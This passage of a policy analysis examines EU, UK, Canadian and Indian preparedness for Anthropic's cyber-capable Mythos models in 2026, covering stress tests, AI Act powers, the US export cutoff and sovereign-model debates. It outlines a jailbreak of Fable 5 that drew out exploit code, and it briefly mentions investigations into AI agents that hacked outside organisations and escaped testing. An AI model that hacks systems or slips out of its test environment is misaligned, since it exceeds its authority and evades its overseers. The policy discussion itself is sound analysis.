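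A week later, the Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said cyber and operational risks had "risen significantly". It pointed to more sophisticated AI agents and to better open-weight models, which anyone can download. In July, Bailey had said that restricted access was one of the things holding attackers back, but warned that downloadable models would eventually make it less effective.

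The Bank's plans for tests are more concrete than its guidance. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) describes four:

| Test | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| CMORG simulation | October 2026 | Disruption at a global cloud provider |
| Authorities' exercise | December 2026 | How financial authorities would coordinate during several simultaneous incidents involving frontier AI |
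| Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test | 2027 | How firms and the wider sector would respond to disruption involving frontier AI and restore services |
| CBEST, the Bank's programme of security tests based on intelligence about real attackers | Update under way | Firms' defences against attackers with newer capabilities |

Some of this work began before Mythos. According to Bailey's July letter, the Bank told the committee on 1 April, six days before Anthropic's announcement, that it was adding AI scenarios to its cyber tests. After the announcement, the emphasis shifted towards attacks that hit many firms at once or spread through shared suppliers. The British stress test could therefore cover what the ECB's 2024 drill left out, depending on how much of the test involves restoring real systems.

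## Were the EU and the UK prepared for systemic cyber risk?

Neither the EU nor the UK was well prepared in April 2026 for the attacks that Claude Mythos Preview made more likely. The UK could test the model but had no legal power to demand access to it. The EU had a law for such models but could not enforce it until August, and it had few people who could test them. Both are better prepared now, but neither has shown that its banks and other critical services could withstand many attacks at once.

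### What the EU asked for and what it got

The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises the most advanced AI models through its AI Office. In April the office had about 140 staff, 36 of them in its safety unit, according to *Preparedness can't wait* (2026), Świeboda's paper for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said the office had "state-of-the-art model evaluation capacity", but confirmed that Anthropic had not given it full early access to Mythos.

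On 6 May the European Parliament's internal market committee debated the model. Anthropic declined to attend, citing short notice. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that Lucilla Sioli, who heads the AI Office, told the committee her office had talked to Anthropic but still had no access. She also said the office's own analysis had found "significant capabilities". Because the office didn't have access to the model, its analysis must have relied on what Anthropic and outside testers had reported.

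Thirty members of the European Parliament from six political groups then called for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to get access. Regnier said that the Commission would make sure it got access, if needed, once its enforcement powers began in August. OpenAI offered the Commission a cyber-capable model of its own. George Osborne, the former British chancellor who led the talks for OpenAI, said the company had also begun contacting member states.

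Commission officials planned to visit Anthropic in San Francisco on 28 May to ask for information and access, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). That weekend Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported.

The two sides still had to agree on terms. One question was how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. The US export order in June caused further delay. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, for defensive use only and without access to the newer Mythos 5.1, as Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reported. ENISA received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week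 of its release.

ENISA got Mythos 5 through an agreement with Anthropic, and Regnier credited "constructive collaboration" with the company. The Commission, not ENISA, has the power to demand a model for evaluation. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* therefore overstates the law's role when it calls the arrangement one of the first clear examples of the system the EU's AI Act was designed to create. The approaching August deadline may have encouraged Anthropic to cooperate, but neither side has said so.

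### Why did Anthropic leave Europe out?

Ieva Ilves, who advises Ukraine's digital ministry and a Finnish cybersecurity company, blamed the EU for its own exclusion from Mythos in *Europe Should Blame Itself for Its Mythos Exclusion*, an essay for the Center for European Policy Analysis. She gave three causes: misguided regulation, a lack of European expertise and Washington's declining trust in its allies. On regulation, she argued that a closed preview might keep the model outside the AI Act, sparing Anthropic paperwork and possible fines.

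EU regulation was probably not the main reason that banks in the EU could not get the model in April. Canadian, Indian and British banks could not get it either, and none of those countries had a comparable law. OpenAI faced the same EU rules but still offered the European Commission a similar model. In June, Anthropic began selling Fable 5, including to European customers.

Ilves's point about expertise is stronger. She wrote that Britain had built AISI to test models, with secure procedures and a 2024 cooperation agreement with the United States, while the EU had legal authority but no equivalent body. The long negotiation over ENISA's terms fits her explanation, because a body that already handled such models securely would have had less to negotiate.

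AISI published its results six days after Anthropic's announcement, and two days later the British government wrote an open letter to business leaders about the risks. Farrell (2026), in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, attributed this speed partly to British hiring practices. AISI can approve new staff faster, and it can pay technical experts double the usual civil service salary because the government counts the cost as research spending. The EU's AI Office hires its technology specialists on contracts that it renews yearly for at most six years. It advertised for a lead scientific adviser in late 2024, but the post was still vacant. Farrell works for Pour Demain, a think tank that campaigns for a better-resourced AI Office, but the differences he describes are specific and would matter to anyone choosing between the two employers.

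The Commission partly conceded the point on 7 July. In the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), officials wrote that the EU was entering the new era "equipped", by which they meant mainly that it had passed the necessary laws. They also acknowledged that most of the leading organisations that test models before release were outside the EU. They planned three remedies:

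- a European capacity for evaluating AI models, including their cyber abilities, in 2027
- a "blueprint" by the end of 2026, with criteria for deciding which European organisations should get access to restricted models
- a secure platform, also by the end of 2026, where public authorities and operators of critical infrastructure can try out AI tools for defence.

The last two depend on AI companies' cooperation. The blueprint will create no new obligations for developers, and users of the safe testing platform must bring their own access to a model and pay for it. A hospital or power company that Anthropic had turned down would therefore be unable to test Mythos there. The Commission also promised to look into buying access jointly with member states, which might give smaller countries more bargaining power. The plan has no legal force, according to The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to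 reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*. The plan also commits the AI Office to joining an evaluation network that Britain's AISI coordinates.

### What the AI Act allows

A second complaint was that EU law did not suit the problem. DORA gives banks no right to a tool like Mythos, but ActuIA noted that American banks have no such right either, so this hardly explains Europe's disadvantage. JPMorganChase had the model because Anthropic chose to provide it.

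The AI Act places its strictest rules for models on the developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, and the Commission can add others. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The law firm CMS, in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, saw little doubt that Mythos would qualify, because the Act's preamble mentions offensive cyber capabilities.

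These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the AI Office could therefore ask questions but not compel answers. It has since had the following powers, which Christoph described in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026):

| Article of the AI Act | What the Commission can do |
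|---|---|
| 91 | Require documents and information from a developer |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, with access to its source code if necessary, when that information is insufficient or its scientific panel raises an alert |
| 93 | Require the developer to reduce a risk or, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| 101 | Impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

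Amendments to the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, just before enforcement began, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). They did not move the August date for the most advanced models. They also gave the AI Office more work, including sole supervision of AI products whose maker also built the underlying model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Yet the team that began enforcement in August reportedly had 36 people, the same number as the safety unit in April. Christoph cited a Pour Demain report that recommended at least 160 by 2030.

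Lawyers and analysts disagreed about whether the AI Act applied to a model that Anthropic did not offer in the EU. The Act covers models that a developer places on the EU market and AI systems whose output is used there. CMS thought it unclear whether a criminal's use of the model against a European company would count as use in the EU, and suggested that Anthropic could probably rely on an exemption for research and testing before release. Farrell argued that the Act's duties begin as early as training if the developer plans to sell the model in the EU.

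Either reading could be right, depending largely on what Anthropic planned. It had said it wanted to release models of this class widely, which supports Farrell's reading, but it never put Mythos Preview on general sale. The question mattered little in practice in April, because the Commission could not have enforced the rules then. By August the question was probably easier to answer for Anthropic's newer models, because the company sells Fable 5, the restricted version of Mythos 5, in Europe.

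*Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, found the legal text mostly adequate. CEPS worried mainly about downloadable models. When Italy banned the Chinese developer DeepSeek's app in January 2025, people could still download the model itself. CEPS proposed putting obligations on the websites that distribute such models, including Hugging Face and GitHub. This might stop casual users, but CEPS noted that the files spread through copies and file-sharing networks, where a determined attacker would still find them.

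So far the Commission has used its powers cautiously. Its AI Act Service Desk describes technical talks with developers as its "first tool of choice". According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), the Commission made its first reported information requests in September, asking some developers, which it did not name, about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. By mid-October it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questioned whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. The Commission does not appear to have used Article 92 to obtain a model.

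Some commentators wanted stronger powers. Farrell proposed requiring developers to get authorisation before putting the riskiest models on the market, as makers of medicines and aircraft do. Świeboda also wanted independent assessment before release, but opposed licensing users because this could shut out the civilian operators who most need help with their defences. Neither proposal would have solved Europe's problem in April, when Anthropic was already withholding its model and European organisations wanted to use it, though authorisation would matter more with a less cautious developer.

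The EU's general cybersecurity laws were not yet fully in force. Despina Spanou, a senior Commission official, told the May hearing that the EU's framework was "designed to be future-proof" and mainly needed proper implementation, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*. But only 21 of the 27 member states had passed national laws to apply NIS2, the directive on security in critical sectors such as energy and health. The Cyber Resilience Act, which requires makers of software and connected devices to build in security and deal with vulnerabilities, will not fully apply until December 2027, 20 months after the threat appeared, and does little for preparedness in the meantime.

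### Angeloni's case for using the models

Ignazio Angeloni of Bocconi University in Milan thought supervisors should treat AI as both a systemic risk and a means of defence. In *AI's Cyber Threat Demands a European Response*, published on 5 June 2026, he reasoned that hackers, whether human or software, are the best at finding weaknesses in a computer system, so banks needed access to Mythos Preview. He believed that Anthropic's expansion of Project Glasswing three days earlier made thorough checks possible but also more urgent, because each new user increased the risk that the model would reach criminals.

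He made three proposals:

1. The ECB should lead a one-off check of the large banks, with a short deadline and outside technical help, if possible from Anthropic. The results should count in the annual review that determines each bank's capital and other requirements.
2. Banks should use AI to build better security systems as well as to find and remove flaws in the ones they have.
3. Banks should share what they learn and not use it to compete, because a weakness in one bank can endanger the others.

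The ECB's July request for action plans resembled Angeloni's first proposal, but the banks assessed themselves, and the ECB did not arrange for them to use Mythos. Angeloni's version would probably have produced better evidence, although it would have given Anthropic a conflict of interest, because the company would have helped judge how badly banks needed products like its own. Angeloni observed that in the software market "dangerous" means effective, and so commercially attractive.

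The second proposal addresses a limit of patching. If a bank used a model to find and fix 50 flaws in an old payments program, the program would still be hard to maintain and would probably contain more flaws. With AI, the bank could perhaps afford to replace the program. Replacement is slower than patching and carries its own risk of outages, so it could not have helped much in 2026.

The first and third proposals also partly conflict. A bank that expects its supervisor to raise its capital requirement because of a flaw has a reason not to discuss the flaw openly. The ECB could reduce this problem by penalising banks for failing to fix flaws but not for reporting them.

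Within about a week of Angeloni's article, which assumed that Europe would now have the model, the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newer models, and ENISA had to wait until September for access. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, published in July, reported that organisations' average time to fix flaws fell by about 47% in 2025 as AI-driven scanning spread, but stressed that defenders benefit only if their access is reliable. The figure supports Angeloni's case for using AI, but it predates Mythos, and other improvements may have contributed to the fall.

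### The case for the basics

Many officials thought Europe was paying too much attention to one model. Central Banking's *Busting Mythos*, which drew on conversations with about a dozen European authorities in May, reported that experts stressed the basics of security. Central banks' risk managers had already worried about AI risks before Mythos. Spanou also warned the Parliament that the EU should not "forget to do the basics" when looking at new models.

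Hans de Vries, ENISA's director of operations, expected a few painful years but no "doomsday". He said companies were already finding and fixing their own flaws with less sophisticated models. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch liberal member of the European Parliament, saw the main risk in legacy software, the old programs that organisations still depend on.

The evidence from April supports this view. AISI had shown only that Mythos Preview could take over a small, weakly defended network, so better ordinary defences were the most plausible protection. They also work against other companies' models, and no foreign government can withdraw them. The argument is weaker for zero-days and flaws in a bank's own software, which a strong model may find before an attacker does.

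Frank Elderson of the ECB said that banks were still right to work on their long-standing security problems but had to solve them faster. He said an attacker could now work back from a patch to the flaw in about 30 minutes, down from several weeks. Those who were more alarmed largely agreed with him on this. The French cybersecurity body Campus Cyber (2026) called the spread of such models a systemic risk for all cyber defences, but it too advised readers not to give in to anxiety, and it said the changes defenders had to make included mass detection of vulnerabilities.

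### Critics of the British approach

Britain's weakness was that AISI depended on companies' goodwill. Farrell pointed this out in April, when the arrangement seemed to be working well. In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI, though comparable American organisations reportedly received it. The Financial Times said this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch.

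The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* collected reactions to the decision. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, called it "just the start of what is to come". He thought any British AI strategy that relied on AISI for more than two more years was "unserious", because the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute dependent on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and called for compulsory independent testing. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thought the decision set a worrying precedent for safety generally, since AISI has more capacity than its American counterpart.

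The government replied that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release only a week earlier. AISI has since published results for GPT-6.2 Astra, so McBride's prediction has not come true for OpenAI's models. It is unclear from one refusal whether Anthropic has changed its policy, but the case shows that AISI could do nothing about a refusal.

Compulsory testing would help Britain, though perhaps only modestly. The EU had held the power to compel testing for a month when Mythos 5.1 came out, and it did not have the model either. A developer could also respond to a British law by delaying its release in Britain, which is a smaller market than the EU. Farrell proposed combining Britain's expertise with the EU's legal powers, and each side does lack what the other has. The evaluation network that AISI coordinates is a step in that direction, but it does not give the Commission's powers to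 AISI or AISI's staff to the AI Office.

### Preparedness in April and in December

In April Britain was much better prepared than the EU to understand the threat. Within a week it had an estimate of the model's abilities based on tests, while the EU's AI Office had to rely on other people's reports. There is less evidence that Britain was better prepared to withstand an attack. The British verdict of "prepared" came from an industry group, while the harsher EU verdict came from the ECB, a supervisor, so comparing them does not show that British banks were safer.

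By December the EU had enforceable powers over developers and action plans from its largest banks, and its cybersecurity agency had two advanced models. It still lacked a testing body like AISI, and its own evaluation capacity was not due until 2027. Britain still led in testing, but had learned that a developer could withhold a model. Neither had published a test in which many banks, or the suppliers they share, had to restore real systems after simultaneous attacks by a frontier model. The British stress test planned for 2027 might provide one.

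## What changed when the US cut off foreign access?

On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. Fable 5 was back worldwide on 1 July, but organisations outside the United States waited longer for Mythos 5. The order did not name Claude Mythos Preview, which Canada's Cyber Centre had received days earlier. Nobody seems to have said publicly whether the Cyber Centre kept it. Other governments then sought assurances from Washington and talked more about building their own models, but none appears to have obtained a binding guarantee of access.

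### The order of 12 June

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday, three days after releasing the models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order was an export control directive that cited national security powers. It covered "any foreign national", inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, known as a deemed export.

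Americans also lost access to the models because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as the company explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A billing address does not show who is using the models, and an American company may employ thousands of foreigners.

The government's letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to make a model do something its safeguards are meant to block. It later confirmed that the order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, its main cloud provider and a launch partner in Project Glasswing.

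The order also did not explain why the government had singled out foreigners. If a jailbreak made Fable 5 dangerous, an American criminal could use it as easily as a foreign one. The government may have used export controls because they were the quickest power available. Earlier that month, the White House had issued an executive order that explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing of AI models. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that critics considered the export controls a de facto licensing system.

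### How serious was the jailbreak?

David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, claimed that Anthropic had refused to "fix the jailbreak or de-deploy" the model, according to the Canadian newsletter The Peak. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a technique that amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular program's code and fix the flaws.

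These accounts are partly compatible. Anthropic argued in its statement that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, which is consistent with having declined to withdraw it. It is harder to judge whether Anthropic also refused to fix the problem, but it did fix it over the next two weeks by training a new filter that it said blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases.

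Anthropic also tested whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything new. Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Every model Anthropic tried could also write such code, even its small Haiku 4.5.

If these results are right, the order removed a model because of something attackers could also do with several other models. But Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in reaching that conclusion, and outsiders cannot repeat the comparison without Amazon's report. Anthropic also wrote that researchers at CAISI, the US government's testing centre, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls.

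The two sides had no agreed way to measure how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can discover it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. It might score higher on the others because the request was simple. An official who cared most about ease of use and a company that cared most about new abilities could read the same report and disagree about whether to withdraw the model.

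### Did the Cyber Centre lose Mythos Preview?

The order did not require Anthropic to cut off the Cyber Centre's original access. It named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic wrote that access to "all other Anthropic models" would not be affected. The Cyber Centre's original access must have been to Mythos Preview, because the centre had it by 2 June, a week before Mythos 5 came out.

Access to Mythos Preview after the order seems to have depended on the organisation. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, which draws on reporting by Bloomberg, names two American organisations that kept it, the network company Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos. Anthropic had invited ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to join Glasswing shortly before the order, but ENISA then learned that it would not get access.

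The Next Web concluded that the pattern followed the export rule rather than merit. But if the rule did not cover Mythos Preview, it cannot fully explain why ENISA was refused. Anthropic may have hesitated to give any powerful model to a foreign agency that week, or the offer may by then have been for Mythos 5. The US government may also have objected informally. Foreign access was already slow before the order, since the governor of the Bank of England had said two weeks earlier that British banks' access was caught up in a process with the US administration.

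Unlike ENISA, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security already had the model. On 24 June, with the controls still in force, it mentioned Project Glasswing as part of its work with industry. This suggests that it was still a member, though not necessarily that it could use the model. BetaKit asked both Anthropic and the Centre whether Canadian organisations had access again, according to its early July article *Canadians can once again access Anthropic's Fable after US lifts ban*. Neither appears to have answered publicly.

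The Cyber Centre may therefore have kept Mythos Preview throughout. If it lost the model, the cause was a decision by Anthropic or an unpublished request from Washington. Either would set a more worrying precedent for Canada than the order itself, because a government that depends on a foreign model could lose it without any rule it can read or challenge.

### How access returned

The United States restored access to its own organisations first. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 again to some "trusted" US firms, according to Reuters' *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Four days later it lifted the controls on both models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed this on X (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

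| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | On general release | Available to a small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Still off | US approves access for some US organisations |
| 1 July | Back worldwide | Only for approved US organisations |
| July | Available | First organisations outside the US |
| September | Available | ENISA begins testing |

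Anthropic's 1 July statement that access to both models was "now restored" is misleading about Mythos 5. Only a select group of US organisations approved by the federal government had regained access to that model, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access for the remaining American and foreign Glasswing partners.

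In July, some foreign bodies, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had access to Mythos 5, while the big British banks and India's cyber response team were still waiting for it.

Fable 5 was also slightly less useful when it returned, because the new filter blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging and passed them to an older model, Opus 4.8. A European or Canadian bank without Mythos had more reason to be concerned than an American bank with it, because checking its own code for flaws is the kind of work the filter is most likely to misclassify as an attack.

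The immediate damage was probably small. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few organisations could have come to depend on it, and GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's older models worked throughout. But the order showed that a government could remove a model within hours, without a new law or a court case. A bank that had spent a year building its defences around Fable 5 would have suffered much more.

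### Carney's warning

Two days after the order, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, spoke to reporters in Ireland on his way to a G7 summit in France. "Nobody has done anything wrong in the situation", he said, but countries would be at fault if they accepted it and did not diversify. He added, "It is never a good idea to have one option." Carney linked the order to his wider effort to make Canada less dependent on the United States, which buys more than 70% of Canada's exports (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*).

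Carney, who ran the Bank of Canada during the 2008 financial crisis, also likened reliance on a few AI models to the links between banks before that crisis, according to *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis* (Stan, 2026). Banks had lent heavily to one another and held similar investments, so trouble at one spread to others that had looked sound. If most banks used the same AI model to detect intruders, a cutoff would leave them all without it on the same day.

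The comparison with 2008 is limited because a bank that loses access to a model can switch to a competitor's, perhaps within days, while banks could not replace the money they lost in 2008 that way. A bank's loss of access also does not by itself make other firms insolvent. The danger would be greatest if an outage coincided with an attack on many banks, because security staff would have no time to adapt to a replacement.

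Diversifying among American companies also gives only limited protection. A Canadian bank that used both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models could have kept using OpenAI's in June, because the order covered only Anthropic. An order covering every advanced American model would cut off both.

### Reactions in Europe and India

European politicians treated the shutdown as a warning about Europe's dependence on foreign technology, a reaction that gave Euronews' *Wake-up call* (2026) its title. In France, Jordan Bardella on the far right and Jean-Luc Mélenchon on the far left both took the shutdown as proof that Europe could not rely on foreign companies for strategic technology, according to *Inside Project Glasswing and the Geopolitical Fight Over Mythos 5 Access*, a blog post by the software company SoftwareSeni. Both had long wanted France to be more independent of the United States, which helps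 explain why they agreed.

The order also gave financial authorities more reason to worry about reliance on AI developers outside the EU. The European Systemic Risk Board adopted its warning about this on 25 June, when nobody in Europe could use either model.

India asked Washington for protection against sudden cut-offs and later said it had a promise of continued access. Officials had also wanted Claude to run on servers in India. That helps banks that must keep their data in the country, but it would not have helped in June, because the order depended on who was using the model, not where the servers were.

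Canada has the same problem. *Anthropic's AI shutdown and the risk to Canada's data centres*, a Digital Journal article reposted by the University of Georgia, warns provinces courting American cloud companies that a data centre on Canadian soil "doesn't change who controls the software running inside it". In October The Logic reported that Anthropic was the client for a planned $10 billion data centre in Nova Scotia. The project might give Canada some bargaining power with Anthropic, but Anthropic would still have to obey orders from Washington.

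### The case for home-grown models

Canadian and European policymakers cited the order as proof that they needed their own AI, according to *U.S. controls on Anthropic show need for AI alternatives, not reliance* (Hemmadi, 2026). In *The Lesson for Canada in the Anthropic Ban*, Chattopadhyay (2026) called AI sovereignty "no longer a 'tomorrow problem'".

Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a Toronto AI company that sells alternatives, called the US order a "massive wake-up call". Cohere claimed that its products gave customers more choice and control because they were increasingly open source and could run on a customer's own hardware. The order gave a similar selling point to Mistral, a French developer that has held talks with European banks. India had already chosen Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru company, in 2025 to build a national model that emphasizes Indian languages.

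Cohere's point about control is sound, even though the company profits from it. If a bank has a copy of a model on its own machines, no foreign government can switch the model off by writing to the developer. This advantage comes from having the copy, not from the developer's nationality. A bank would be equally protected by a downloaded Chinese model, whereas a Canadian model that ran only on an American company's cloud could still be cut off.

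Control over a model does not make it good at finding software flaws. Cohere's claims do not show that its models can do this as well as Mythos 5, and Mistral's talks show only that some banks were interested in a European supplier. Fluency in Indian languages does not make a model good at spotting a memory error in a payments program. Before choosing any of these models for cyber defence, a bank would need test results on that kind of work, preferably from someone other than the seller.

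### Cost, capability and time

Geist (2026), a law professor at the University of Ottawa, thought Canadians had worried about who controlled their data and infrastructure but had overlooked the risk of being locked out of the most capable models. This could leave Canada in what he called "the second tier of AI". A weaker national model would not solve that problem. *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI* (Rieger, 2026) reports that some Canadians therefore reached the opposite conclusion to Cohere's and wanted middle powers to guarantee their access to foreign models.

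The evidence on capability supports Geist. Even Kimi K3, the downloadable Chinese model, fell well short of the best American models in the British and American government tests in July. Cohere, Mistral and Sarvam would have to catch up with Kimi K3 before they could challenge Anthropic.

Catching up is expensive, and a country would have to keep paying. The leading American developers spend billions of dollars a year, and Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview with a stronger model in two months. A government-funded model that matched Mythos Preview in 2028 would be badly out of date. Most developers also train their models on chips from the American company Nvidia, so even a Canadian or French model would depend partly on US export policy.

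For cyber defence, the strongest objection to building a national model is the time it would take. If Anthropic's forecast was right, many other developers would have models comparable to Mythos Preview within a year, and a national programme begun that summer was unlikely to produce one before then.

These objections are weaker if the aim is a fallback rather than a replacement. A bank can use an American model to search old code for flaws, and wait three weeks if Washington cuts off access. It cannot pause monitoring its network for intruders, so it might give that job to a less capable model on its own machines. Carney's advice to have more than one option supports this arrangement more than it supports trying to match Anthropic, and the arrangement would also cost much less.

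### Promises since June

The United States gained most clearly from the settlement. Anthropic promised the US government expanded early access to powerful new models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and advance copies of its threat reports. It made no similar commitments to Canada, India or the EU, and wrote only that it hoped the arrangement might be the start of a template for global coordination. The US government could therefore expect to learn of a serious jailbreak of Fable before the Canadian or Indian government did.

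Other governments have looser arrangements, such as ENISA's agreement with Anthropic, information sharing between Canada and Britain, and the US government's assurance to India. None appears to have published terms that would let a government object to another cut-off.

The broadest agreement to share warnings is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries, including France and Canada, signed on 9 November. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. One safety group complained that the agreement was too weak to be effective.

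The promise to share alerts could be valuable to Canada, but it has no deadline. The Cyber Centre asks organisations to prepare for attacks within hours of a flaw's discovery, so a warning from Anthropic or OpenAI would be useful only if it came quickly. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the call, so Washington made no promise under it to warn its allies before another export order or to exempt their cyber agencies from one.
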